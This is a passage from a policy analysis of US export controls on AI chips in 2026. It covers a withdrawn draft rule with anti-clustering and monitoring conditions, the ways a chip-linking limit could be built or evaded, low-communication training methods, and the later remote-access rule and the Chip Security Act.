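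The driver is the program through which a server's operating system controls its GPUs. A limit in the driver could prevent a job from starting if it used GPUs outside an approved list. But each copy of the driver would have direct access only to the GPUs in its own server. If every four-GPU tray ran its own copy, the university would have 125 copies after the first purchase and 275 after the second, and each copy would need a reliable list of the other trays it could work with.

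The university could also remove the limit. Blackwell GPUs, including the GB300, require a driver whose core component is open source, as Armstrong explained in *NVIDIA Transitions Fully Towards Open-Source GPU Kernel Modules* (2024). The component's licenses permit changes, so a competent programmer could produce a version without the limit. Telemetry might still report a driver version to the exporter, but an altered driver could report a false one.

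Nvidia could instead put the limit in firmware that comes with the driver. NVIDIA's *GSP Firmware* describes a small processor on some GPUs that takes over setup and management tasks from the driver, using firmware files included in the driver package. A limit in those files would still reach customers through an ordinary driver update. If the GPU accepted only files that Nvidia had signed, the university could no longer edit the limit, though it could still decline the update.

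### Signed firmware in chips, network cards and switches

The GB300's network card, the ConnectX-8, has a root of trust that lets it start only with authentic firmware. The university can choose some settings but cannot write its own firmware without Nvidia's private key. Nvidia could use this protection as follows:

1. It signs a list of the network cards attached to the first 500 chips.
2. Each card checks the signature and stores the list.
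3. Before opening a fast connection, the card asks the device at the far end to prove its identity.
4. If that device is not on the list, the card refuses the connection or slows it down.

The network cards already have a basic way to restrict speed. Nvidia's *ConnectX-8 Firmware Release Notes* give commands that set which speeds a port may use. The owner currently controls this setting, so Nvidia would have to reserve that control for itself. Most traffic passes through switches, so a card would have to identify the card beyond the switch as well as the device it connects to directly.

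In the example, the 600 new chips would arrive with their own list. To combine them with its existing chips, the university would have to ask Nvidia for a list covering all 1,100, and Nvidia could refuse until BIS granted a license. The university would also have to request a new list whenever a card failed. This would be inconvenient, but the requests would give Nvidia regular evidence that the installation still existed.

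GPU firmware could also help. Nvidia's H100 has counters for traffic over NVLink and over the server connection, and Ansari reports a RAND suggestion that chipmakers could adapt such counters to enforce limits. Nvidia designed the counters to find faults, and Ansari considers adapting them the weakest of three metering designs against a hostile owner. A counter would show that a chip was sending a lot of data but not whether the data was going to a forbidden group.

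An update could probably add some of these features to chips already in use. Nvidia has added attestation to an earlier network card through a firmware release, and it supplies a tool to update firmware on installed systems. Petrie thought that existing AI chips could support offline licensing within a year. A limit on links would probably take longer because it has to identify other devices, while a license meter only has to count the chip's own clock cycles.

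The university might not want the update for its first 500 chips. Petrie suggests making updates a condition of future purchases or of the warranty. Nvidia could, for instance, ship the 600 new chips only after the older cards had sent signed reports showing that they run the required firmware. Its attestation service already holds reference values for checking ConnectX-8 firmware. The firmware could still be flawed even if the reports were correct, and Petrie warns that attackers could exploit a single flawed release indefinitely on chips that never installed a later version.

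### A limit anchored in a root of trust

Signed firmware already depends on a root of trust to check the signature. In the strongest form, the root of trust would also protect the list of members and the keys the chips need to exchange data. This would amount to a fixed set. The university's two groups would have different keys, so neither could read data from the other.

With a strict fixed set, even Nvidia could not merge the groups later. If BIS licensed the 1,100 chips as one cluster, the university would have to replace hardware to use the license. An adjustable cap would avoid that but would be somewhat less secure.

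An update could not turn existing chips into a complete system of this kind. The GB300 has a root of trust and can sign reports about itself, but enforcing which chips belong to a group requires more than protecting one chip's firmware. Ansari found that the H100's protected computing mode covered work on a single GPU, with support for several GPUs planned for a later generation. That support would secure data shared between chips but would not limit how many chips a group could contain.

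### How well earlier vendor limits held

Nvidia has tried before to restrict how customers use its chips. In February 2021, during a shortage of graphics cards, it announced that its new RTX 3060 would detect when an owner was mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum and cut the mining speed by about half. The limit combined checks in the driver, the firmware and the chip. Within about a month, Nvidia mistakenly released a developer driver that removed the limit on some cards. Nvidia introduced a revised version of the limit that spring and extended it to other models, but by May 2022 mining software ran most of the limited cards at full speed.

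So the revised limit lasted about a year against many owners who could earn more every day without it. A cluster limit would apply to far fewer owners, and most would depend on Nvidia for repairs and future chips. It would also be simpler in one respect, because it would not have to distinguish one kind of work from another, as Petrie notes the mining limit did. But a year is short compared with the working life of a data center chip, and Nvidia's mistake in 2021 shows that a vendor can undo its own limit.

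Intel On Demand, a scheme for Intel's Xeon server processors, is closer to a license held in the chip. Customers pay to switch on features already in the processor, and each license works on only one processor. No successful attack on the scheme became widely known, but that is weak evidence of its security, because customers could buy the feature or do without it. A buyer whom BIS would refuse a license could not pay to remove a cluster limit, so they would have more reason to attack the limit.

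### Comparison with BIS's 2023 idea and the fixed set

The 256-chip product on which the Bureau of Industry and Security sought comments in 2023 had much the same purpose as the anti-clustering condition. Both would have let buyers use powerful chips in limited numbers without letting them build up a large cluster. They differ mainly in who would have been responsible for the limit after the sale:

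| Proposal | Where the limit sits | Who enforces it | What it assumes about the buyer | When it could be ready |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIS's 2023 example | In the product's chips and network cards | The devices themselves | May try to get around the limit | After new development, with no date given |
| Fixed set | In the chips of the pod | The devices themselves | May tamper with the equipment | 18 months to 4 years for secure hardware, by CNAS's estimate |
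| Anti-clustering condition | In software of an unknown kind | The recipient, under threat of penalties | Will keep an agreement, or fears the penalties | At once for settings, perhaps within a year for firmware |
| Monitoring condition | No limit on the chips | The exporter, which can report to BIS | Will stay in contact and supply honest data | At once for basic telemetry |

A fixed set has to work even if the buyer is hostile, so its designers have to plan for physical attacks. The draft's conditions could have relied on weaker technology because the buyer would have agreed to them. They could also have applied to chips on sale in March 2026, but they would have worked best on buyers who were unlikely to cause trouble.

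The draft would also have given chipmakers less reason than the 2023 idea to spend money on secure hardware, unless better hardware also reduced the cost of monitoring. Under the 2023 idea, a chipmaker that built a convincing limit could have sold the product widely without monitoring its customers, but under the draft it would still have had to monitor the chips in each exempt sale.

### Was the draft a form of hardware-enabled governance?

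On one reading, the draft would have been the first regulatory use of hardware-enabled governance. Its purpose supports this reading, as does a broad definition of the term. O'Gara and colleagues include mechanisms that vendors deliver entirely through firmware or driver updates, as long as the mechanisms use security features in the hardware. They also count network cards and switches. By their definition, signed firmware that blocked links between the university's two groups would qualify.

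Cluster-management settings are harder to classify because the network hardware does the blocking but follows the customer's instructions. The same partitions would restrain the university if Nvidia held the management key, but when the university holds it, they only make its promise easier to keep. How to classify the draft's conditions therefore depends less on whether they relied on software or hardware than on who could have changed the limit.

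The word "first" also needs some qualification, because earlier US rules had defined clusters and invited technical checks. Ansari describes a 2023 executive order that required reports on clusters capable of more than 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second and with networking above 100 gigabits per second. A cluster of GB300s would have needed about 6,700 chips to reach the computing threshold at peak 4-bit speed. The AI diffusion rule, which BIS issued days before President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, asked large data center operators how they would verify the location of their chips. Making a technical limit on links a condition of sale would have been new, but BIS never put the draft rule into force.

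On the other reading, the draft contained an ordinary license condition that the buyer would carry out with software. The reported wording favors this reading, because Reuters wrote that the recipient would have to "agree to use" the software, which implies that it could choose not to. A fixed set would need no such agreement, since the chips would arrive with the limit in place. Reuters also mentioned no certified product or secure hardware.

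Even so, the condition would have gone further than most. The January 2026 rule covers what a Chinese customer will do with its chips and how it will screen remote users, but leaves the chips fully functional. The draft would have required the customer to disable some of the chips' functions. Breaking the condition would also have taken a technical step, such as changing a partition or replacing a driver, which might have left a record.

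The evidence favors the second reading. BIS could have accepted only signed firmware that the customer could not replace, which would have made the condition a form of hardware-enabled governance, and the word "software" does not exclude that. But the rule was meant to apply soon to chips already on the market, so BIS would more likely have accepted management software, perhaps with a written certification.

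### How the two conditions depended on each other

Monitoring could have made weak software more useful by exposing changes that the software could not prevent. Suppose the university uses InfiniBand partitions and sends Nvidia a daily list of the devices in each one. If an administrator merges the partitions, the next list shows one partition of 1,100 devices instead of two with 500 and 600. Nvidia can ask for an explanation, and an honest university can reverse the change the same day. This might work nearly as well as a hardware limit for accidents and careless staff.

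The software would also have helped with monitoring. Without a rule against linking, heavy traffic between the university's two groups would be legal, and Nvidia would have to guess whether the work was worrying. With the rule, any connection between the groups would be a breach, whatever the chips were computing. Nvidia could check a list of devices without examining the university's research, which might also make customers more willing to accept the monitoring.

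The data would have to arrive quickly to be useful. A GB300's peak 8-bit speed is about two and a half times that of the H800s on which DeepSeek trained its V3 model. At the same efficiency, 1,100 GB300s could repeat that training run in about 42 days. A daily report would reveal the link almost at once, but a quarterly report could arrive after the university had finished the model. Nvidia could then end its support and BIS could impose penalties, but neither could take back the model.

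Even frequent reports would leave some gaps. If the university bought 500 chips from Nvidia and 600 from AMD, each exporter would monitor only its own chips and would lack the records identifying the other group. BIS would have needed to collect reports from both companies or require each to report unexplained outside connections.

The most serious gap concerns a buyer who intends to cheat from the start. With management settings or a driver limit, the buyer would control both the software restricting the chips and much of the data sent to the exporter, so it could remove the limit while still sending records that show the chips in separate groups. Signed reports from chips and network cards would make this harder, because the buyer could not forge them without the devices' keys, but they would still depend on the buyer to keep the devices connected. If a shell company took delivery of 999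 chips and then cut off contact, Nvidia would know something was wrong but might not know where the chips were. Of the five forms, only a limit anchored in a root of trust would be designed to keep working after contact was cut off.

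## What a limit on linking chips would have restricted

If the software had worked perfectly and blocked only links to chips outside the installation, a buyer could still have run 999 GB300s as one machine, which is enough to train a large model from scratch in a few months. The limit would mainly have hindered buyers who wanted to combine several installations, and it might not have stopped even them, because some newer training methods need very little communication.

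### How much training 999 chips can do

Developers measure the size of a training run by its total number of operations:

operations = number of chips × peak speed × utilization × time

Nvidia lists 360 petaflops for a GB300 rack at 16 bits, or 5 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second for each GPU. That figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut that skips zeros and rarely helps in large training runs. Without sparsity, the cloud company Verda gives 2.5 × 10<sup>15</sup> at 16 bits and 5 × 10<sup>15</sup> at 8 bits. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, a proposal for checking that data centers are not secretly training frontier models, assumes 40 percent utilization, meaning that chips reach 40 percent of their peak speed in practice. Meta reported 38 to 43 percent for its largest Llama 3 model.

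At 16-bit precision and 40 percent utilization, 999 chips perform about 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second, or 2.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> in 30 days and 7.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> in 90 days. Training takes six operations per parameter per token by the usual estimate, so a buyer could train a 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens in 73 days.

Training at 8 bits would double these totals only if utilization stayed the same, and utilization would probably fall. DeepSeek trained V3 largely at 8 bits and reached only about 17 percent of its chips' 8-bit peak. At that rate, 999 GB300s would perform 6.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations in 90 days, slightly fewer than in the 16-bit estimate.

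| Benchmark | Operations | Time on 999 GB300s, 16 bits | Time at 8 bits, if utilization stays at 40 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold in the EU's AI Act | 10<sup>25</sup> | 116 days | 58 days |
| Former US reporting threshold | 10<sup>26</sup> | 3.2 years | 1.6 years |
| Grok 4 (estimate) | 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 16 years | 8 years |
| Claude Mythos (speculative estimate) | 10<sup>27</sup> | 32 years | 16 years |

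Ansari explains that EU law presumes a general-purpose model above the EU threshold poses systemic risk and requires its developer to assess the risks and report serious incidents. The US threshold came from the revoked 2023 executive order.

The figures for particular models are less certain. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, estimates that xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The estimate for Anthropic's Mythos is a guess by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, based on the company's overall computing supply. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes his guess.

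Anthropic's figures suggest that a strong model can be trained with less computation. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic stated in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it had released that year used no more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and many used considerably less. These totals include training after the initial stage. A reply to the post pointed out that the largest models, such as Mythos, could still have used more.

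One installation would therefore have been too slow for a 10<sup>26</sup> run, but ten linked at full efficiency could have finished it in 116 days. The anti-clustering condition would have mattered most to a buyer trying to link installations this way. If the software had instead limited clusters to one rack, each rack of 72 chips would have needed more than four years to reach even 10<sup>25</sup>.

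### Training that rarely exchanges data

In ordinary data parallelism, chips pool their gradients after every batch. A team at Google DeepMind introduced a method in 2023, called DiLoCo (for "distributed low-communication"), that lets separate groups of chips work alone for much longer:

1. Each group starts with the same copy of the model and its own share of the data.
2. It trains its copy for many steps, often 100 to 500, without contacting the others.
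3. It subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with, which gives a record of its overall change.
4. The groups average their changes and use the result to update the shared model.
5. Every group takes the updated model and begins another round.

If *θ* is the shared model at the start of a round and *θ<sub>m</sub>* is the copy that group *m* has trained, the average change across *M* groups is:

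Δ = (1/*M*) × Σ (*θ* − *θ<sub>m</sub>*)

The simplest update would subtract Δ from *θ*, which averages the copies. In the DiLoCo experiments, adding momentum, which carries over part of the direction of earlier rounds, produced much better models.

Take a model with 70 billion parameters, whose changes fill 140 gigabytes at two bytes each. If two groups exchange them every 500 steps and each step lasts 10 seconds, the average traffic is small:

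140 gigabytes ÷ (500 × 10 seconds) = 0.028 gigabytes per second

BIS's 2023 example of a cap would have allowed 1 gigabyte per second, about 36 times the average rate needed to exchange 140 gigabytes every 83 minutes. Each exchange would take 140 seconds, so the chips would lose less than 3 percent of their time even if they stopped to wait. Ordinary training, with an exchange after every step, would need 14 gigabytes per second.

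Developers can reduce the traffic further by rounding the numbers to fewer bits, sending only the largest changes, or sending one part of the model while the chips keep training. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) reports that one combination of these methods cut the required bandwidth to a hundredth of what ordinary data parallelism needs.

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest run of this kind that its developers had documented by March 2026. Volunteers trained a model with 72 billion parameters on 1.1 trillion tokens over the internet. Up to 20 volunteers contributed to each round, each with at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, and at least 70 took part over the whole run. They sent only one in 64 of the changes to the model's parameters, each rounded to 2 bits.

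| Run | Parameters | Groups of chips | Training between exchanges | Time per exchange | Share of time spent training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | Up to 14, with 8 H100s each | 38 minutes | 8.3 minutes | 82% |
| SparseLoCo test (2025) | 8 billion | 15, with 8 H200s each | 4.5 minutes | 12 seconds | 96% |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | Up to 20, with 8 B200s each | 20 minutes | 70 seconds | 94.5% |

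Covenant-72B scored 67.1 percent on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Llama 2 70B, a 2023 model of similar size that Meta trained in a data center on almost twice as much text, scored 65.6 percent. Consilience 40B, an earlier model trained over the internet, scored 24.2 percent, about what guessing would produce. Models trained over the internet had therefore improved a great deal, though Covenant-72B matched a model that was almost three years old.

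Lidin and colleagues assume that each participant could download at 500 megabits per second and upload at 110. At that upload speed, sending an update compressed as they describe would take about 143 seconds, twice the reported time for the whole exchange, so the actual links were probably faster. Even connections eight times as fast would have stayed within BIS's cap.

In the original DiLoCo, every group has to wait for the slowest one. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), Douillard, Rush and colleagues at Google let each group continue at its own pace while a central program merges whatever updates have arrived. They tested models of up to 9 billion parameters with eight groups. A 5-billion-parameter model trained this way needed about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth and averaged 69.8 on a set of language tests, compared with 70.1 after ordinary training.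 The method also worked across two generations of Google's own chips, which would suit a buyer whose installations date from different years.

*Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) reduces waiting by letting the groups' copies of the model differ slightly instead of making them identical after each round. In its experiments, the chips spent much more of their time computing, and the models learned about as well as with DiLoCo or slightly worse.

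### Whether anti-clustering software would have noticed

DiLoCo normally needs each group to hold a complete copy of the model and the records kept while training it. Lucid Computing estimates that this takes about 16 bytes per parameter in conventional training. With 288 gigabytes per chip, 999 GB300s could hold both for a model of 18 trillion parameters, three times Lucid's estimate of the size of Anthropic's Fable. A single rack could hold both for a model of 1.3 trillion. Memory would therefore have been an obstacle if the software had separated the racks, but not if it had allowed all 999 chips to work together.

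Each participant in Covenant-72B uploaded its changes to a commercial cloud storage service, and the others downloaded them from there, so the participants did not connect their chips to one another. Software that checked which chips were linked, or how fast the links were, would have found only a server sending and receiving files. To stop the exchange, the software would have had to inspect the files or limit all outside traffic, including the ordinary internet connection.

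A lawyer might still have called the result a cluster. Sastry and colleagues' broad definition would cover Covenant-72B, though Reuters' explanation of the term is less clear. A buyer could therefore have run the software as agreed and still broken the rule, or followed the rule while doing what it was probably meant to prevent.

A limit would need to do much more to obstruct such methods. Lucid Computing proposes capping each 72-chip group's outside traffic at 1 gigabit (0.125 gigabytes) per second and sending incoming requests to randomly chosen groups, so that one group cannot reliably pass data to another. Lucid estimates that secretly training a model ten times the size of today's largest would then take at least 350 times as many chip-hours. The estimate comes from an AI-generated analysis, and nobody has tested the design against an attacker. The design also depends on the model being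 far too large for one group. The 70-billion-parameter model above fits easily in one, and its traffic of 0.028 gigabytes per second is well below the cap.

### Running models and reinforcement learning

The anti-clustering condition would have had little effect on buyers who only wanted to run existing models, for purposes such as surveillance or hacking. One GB200 rack, the predecessor of the GB300 rack, could hold a model of 6 trillion parameters at one byte each and produce about 100,000 tokens per second, by Lucid's estimate. The incoming text would take no more than about 6 megabytes per second, even with extra data for encryption and formatting. Thirteen racks could each run a separate copy of the model without exchanging data.

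Reinforcement learning involves both running a model and training it. According to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, Anthropic, 2026), it follows pretraining, the initial training on text, and teaches models skills such as solving science problems and writing code. In a typical setup, some chips run the model to produce many attempts at each problem, and a program scores the attempts. Other chips then adjust the model to make the better attempts more likely and send the new version to the chips running the model.

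Producing the attempts takes much of the computing, and the chips that do it can work separately. They can also use a version of the model that is a few updates old, so they don't have to wait for each new one. Epoch AI describes INTELLECT-2, a training run in which more than 800 machines around the world helped train a 32-billion-parameter model this way. The machines producing attempts did four times as much computing as those updating the model, so 80 percent of the work could take place outside the central cluster.

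A buyer with several exempt installations could have used one to update that model and the others to generate attempts. The traffic between them would have fit under BIS's old cap. The attempts would have come back as text. At two bytes per parameter, a new version of the model is 64 gigabytes and would take 64 seconds to send at 1 gigabyte per second.

The buyer would not have needed to pretrain a model either, since INTELLECT-2 started from QwQ-32B, a model with public weights. Lucid concedes that its own, much stricter design would not prevent reinforcement learning or fine-tuning inside a single rack. A rule aimed at clusters therefore leaves out a part of AI development that matters more as developers rely more on reinforcement learning. A limit on total computing over time would cover it, but would also count harmless users' work.

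### What evasion would still have cost

A cluster limit would still have some effect, because training in separate groups takes more computing, and the penalty grows with the number of groups. According to Epoch AI, going from one group to eight is equivalent to cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. If the penalty kept growing at that rate, ten installations would do the useful work of about six, and the 10<sup>26</sup> run would take about 180 days instead of 116. Google found only a small penalty with eight groups, which suggests that newer methods may lower it, but its models were small.

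Exchanging data less often also makes the trained model less accurate. In a small language-model test in *Distributed Low-Communication Training with Decoupled Momentum Optimization* (2025), two machines using DiLoCo exchanged 94 gigabytes when they synchronized every 128 steps and 23.6 gigabytes when they synchronized every 512. Perplexity, a measure of error in predicting text, rose from 35.35 to 36.37, compared with 34.13 for ordinary training. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) attributes such declines in accuracy to the averaging step, which combines the groups' changes imperfectly after they have trained separately.

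The engineering is harder as well. Late in the Covenant run, progress stalled and the developers had to reduce the size of each shared update. A frontier developer would face such problems on a far larger scale, since Covenant-72B took roughly 5 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, about 1/200 as many as a 10<sup>26</sup> run.

Epoch AI considers frontier training over the internet technically feasible but thinks independent projects are unlikely to gather enough chips this decade. Gathering chips would be less of an obstacle for buyers using the draft's exemption. In December 2025, the largest active network Epoch AI found performed 9 × 10<sup>17</sup> useful operations per second, slightly less than the 999 GB300s in one exempt installation. A buyer with ten such installations would have ten large blocks of identical chips and would not have to depend on volunteers.

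But such a buyer would have to keep the project secret across ten purchases, each with its own contract, monitoring data, and on-site staff who might talk. Splitting the work also makes it harder to recognize, though. Ansari reports that software has identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy from signals such as power use and network traffic, but only when data centers cooperated. Accuracy fell when the training was spread across several providers, and researchers have not systematically tested the software against users who try to disguise their work.

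The condition may also have had more to do with resale and smuggling than with training. Trade data suggest that smugglers moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia (Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). At the $25,000 per H100 implied by Burga's figures, $3 billion would buy 120,000 H100s, or about 120 orders of just under 1,000. If shell companies had placed those orders under the exemption and a lasting limit had stayed with the chips, the final buyer would have received 120 separate groups instead of one cluster. The chips would have been worth less to a frontier developer, though still useful for running models.

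This explanation fits an exemption for small orders better than the idea that the limit was meant to control training, because 999 chips are already a substantial training cluster. It also fits the monitoring condition. But the limit would have reduced the value of smuggled chips only if it was much harder to remove than ordinary management settings.

### Costs to universities and computing centers

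A university with three racks and no plans for more would have lost little. The limit would mainly have restricted institutions that expand in stages, as many do because their funding arrives in stages. Suppose a national computing center buys ten racks (720 GB300s) one year and ten more the next. If it can't link the two sets, it has 1,440 chips but can't run a job on 1,000 of them. A job that needed 600 chips would also have to wait if only 300 were free in each set.

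The center could apply for a license to join the two halves, but the wait might delay a project with a fixed grant period. It could also order all twenty racks at once, but it would then need a license from the start and might not yet have the money.

The limit would be harder to work around in scientific simulations than in AI training. A climate model, for example, divides the atmosphere into blocks and assigns them to different chips. At every time step, each chip needs the latest wind, temperature and pressure from the neighboring blocks, because weather moves across the boundaries. A climate scientist following the rule therefore could not use DiLoCo, in which chips work alone for 500 steps and then average their results, although an AI developer could use it to evade the rule.

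Many of these simulations need 64-bit arithmetic, which the GB300 does slowly. Nvidia lists 100 teraflops at 64 bits for a whole rack, so 999 chips would do about as much 64-bit computing as 21 H100s. A climate center would more likely buy other chips, but many of those, including the H100, also count as AI chips under US rules. The exemption might therefore have limited machines whose owners never meant to train AI.

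Monitoring could also have caused trouble for such centers. Ansari notes that power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation, molecular simulation or financial modeling, and found no published study of how often relying on it would raise false alarms.

Joint research would have been another difficult case. If a university lab had lent eight spare chips to a project like Covenant-72B, they would have joined others in a single training run, and the lab might have broken its agreement without changing any software settings. A stricter limit would have made such cases clearer but restricted researchers more. In Lucid's design, for example, each rack can only answer requests to a model, which the company admits would disrupt fine-tuning, interactive debugging and experimental code.

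O'Gara and colleagues argue that hardware controls should focus on the few developers who use very large numbers of chips, often more than 100,000 H100s, and leave startups and academic researchers alone. The draft's reported conditions did nearly the reverse, since the reports mention anti-clustering software only for the smallest installations. Larger buyers could apparently have linked their chips without restriction.

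## Monitoring and licensing after the withdrawal, March to December 2026

By early December 2026, Nvidia had made monitoring a requirement for some foreign customers, and Congress was close to requiring a form of it by law. The anti-clustering condition did not appear in the rules and bills that followed the draft. BIS wrote a new rule on computing power abroad, but it covers who uses the chips and does not stop owners from linking them.

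### Export promotion and the May guidance

The Commerce Department opened its American AI Exports Program in March 2026, the month it withdrew the draft. The program, which stems from a July 2025 executive order, invites groups of American companies to offer foreign buyers complete packages of chips, cloud services, models and applications. The government can support the packages it selects, but the exporters still need any licenses the EAR require. The program therefore did not replace the draft's exemption. Buyers in most countries did not need an exemption, because the withdrawal left them free to buy without a license.

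On May 31, BIS confirmed that its November 2023 license requirement for companies with a parent in China or another country under a US arms embargo still applied. Companies had asked because the diffusion rule moved the requirement to a different section of the EAR, as the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) explains, and BIS had since set that rule aside. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) notes that the requirement covers subsidiaries in any country.

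So a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia needed a license to buy a single GB300 but, on the usual reading of the rules, could rent thousands from a Malaysian cloud company without a license.

### The November rule on remote access

That reading came from BIS, which advised in 2009 that the EAR did not cover the supply of computing power through the cloud and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein. BIS narrowed the position with an interim final rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, while the public still had 60 days to comment.

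The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS" (*US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, 2026).

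The official text, Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires a license to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if two things are true:

- The data center will give a significant amount of computing power, directly or indirectly, to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau, China or another country under a US arms embargo.
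- The exporter, or whoever is reselling or transferring the chips, has "knowledge" of this. In the EAR, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, so deliberately ignoring the evidence is no defense.

BIS reviews these applications case by case. If a data center starts supplying such a company after the sale, its owner or operator, or another party making the transfer, must also get a license. Data centers that were already supplying such companies have until February 17, 2027, 90 days from the effective date, to get a license or "face future export restrictions".

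"Significant" means a combined TPP of more than 12 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s, or to 200 GB300s with a TPP of 60,000 each, which would fill fewer than three racks. At the efficiency DeepSeek reported, 200 GB300s could repeat the training of its V3 model in less than eight months, so a Chinese developer can still rent a useful amount of computing power without triggering the requirement.

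The threshold applies to a single data center or to "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describe as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Suppose a cloud company rents 150 GB300s to a Chinese customer at each of two sites. Each site's TPP is 9 million, which is under the threshold, but if the sites are linked, the total is 18 million and the company needs a license. Morrison Foerster advise operators with several sites to consider separating the computing power that serves such customers from the rest.

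The definition may not cover every way of training across sites. A Chinese developer could rent 190 GB300s from each of five unrelated cloud companies and use a method like DiLoCo to combine the results a few times a day. The five sites would exchange files but would not balance workloads or run as a unified whole. If the definition excludes this arrangement, no operator would exceed the threshold or have reason to know about the other four.

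The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", such as the software an online store uses to suggest products. Only this exemption makes the remote-access license depend on what the chips are computing. The cloud providers' trade association told BIS in 2024 that providers generally cannot see what their customers are computing. A Chinese retailer that rents 500 GB300s for recommendations could use them at night to train a different model, and the operator might have only the retailer's word and the pattern of activity as evidence of how the chips were used.

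### Five added countries and the duty to check

A separate part of the rule requires a license to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever will use them. BIS considers the risk of diversion in these countries higher than normal. In 2025, Burga had proposed tighter limits for the first four. The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

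Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the US can still receive chips in the five countries without this license if the exporter or another party to the transaction reports it. BIS's summary of the rule mentions no exception for small installations there. The rule also removes most of the diffusion rule, including several of its license exceptions. Morrison Foerster lists only the manufacturing exception as surviving, so the rule evidently removes the 2025 exception for small purchases.

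The new rule's effect on small buyers depends on where they are. A Malaysian university that wants one GB300 rack now needs a license, whereas the March draft might have let it buy the rack under the exemption. The draft would also have covered a Japanese university, which now needs no license and has no conditions to accept.

Exporters, data centers and foreign chip factories must carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including any direct or indirect ownership or control by people in the embargoed countries. BIS's summary lists no requirement for telemetry, signed proof of identity or location checks. In it, BIS threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and new license requirements, which gives their governments a reason to watch their own data centers.

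Data center operators are better placed than Nvidia to do most of this checking because they know how many chips each customer rents, but they may not know who is behind the customer. A Chinese developer could rent through a shell company in a third country, much as smugglers have bought chips. The rule's reference to indirect access would make that a violation but would not make it easy to detect.

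### Users instead of connections

The November rule and the March draft both tried to deal with chips that had already left the US. They started from different ideas of what makes a chip dangerous:

| | March draft, as reported | November rule |
|---|---|---|
| Main test | Where the chips go and how many there are | Who uses the chips, and whether they go to a high-risk country |
| Small amounts | Possible exemption below 1,000 chips, with two conditions | No remote-access license up to a TPP of 12 million (200 GB300s) |
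| Continuing duty | Exporter monitors the chips | Owner or operator needs a license if the users change |
| Links between chips | Recipient's software prevents a cluster | Allowed, but linked data centers count together |

Under the November rule, a cloud company in Japan could buy 5,000 GB300s, connect them all and train a large model for a Japanese customer without a license. It would need a license to rent 250 of them to a Chinese company, even if those 250 never exchanged any data. By contrast, the anti-clustering condition on small installations would have restricted an honest university that wanted to add a second set of racks, but no reported part of it would have stopped the university from renting chips to a Chinese company.

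The emphasis on users fits the evidence about smuggling and rented computing power better than a limit on links does. It directly addresses a Chinese company's access to chips in Malaysia without interfering with climate scientists or universities that expand in stages. Its weakness is that operators have to find out who their customers really are. A limit on links would still have applied to a customer who lied, provided the customer could not remove it.

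The reference to linked data centers is the closest the rule comes to the anti-clustering condition. It gives some operators a reason to leave their data centers unlinked, but it does not ban links or require software to prevent them. Neither the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) summary nor Morrison Foerster's list of the main changes mentions such software. BIS keeps individual export licenses confidential, so it could have included a limit on links in one without the public knowing.

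### What the Chip Security Act would require

Monitoring has made more progress in Congress. Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga, both Republicans, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The act would require advanced chips to have a way of verifying their location before they can be exported, require companies to report possible diversion, and have the Commerce Department study further methods.

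The sponsors of the Chip Security Act have since loosened its central requirement. The July 2025 redraft, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), gave Commerce a year after enactment to impose the requirement, up from 180 days. It also changed "outfitted with" to "secured by", which leaves more room for checks that are not part of the chip.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a broader version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. Its definition, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), allows software, firmware and hardware mechanisms as well as physical ones, including "periodic on-site audits or inventories". An amendment published by the House Rules Committee (2026) in June drops the explicit location requirement and instead requires the mechanism to allow "reliable verification" of whether someone has illegally diverted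 the chip to a destination of concern.

Commerce would decide which mechanisms to accept, so the act could lead to quite different kinds of monitoring. If it required a signed reply to a timed signal, Nvidia would have regular evidence about each chip that stayed online. If it accepted audits, an inspector might visit a university once a year and count the racks. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that owners who know when an inspection is coming can move chips in and out beforehand, which the Malaysian smuggling case shows is a real problem.

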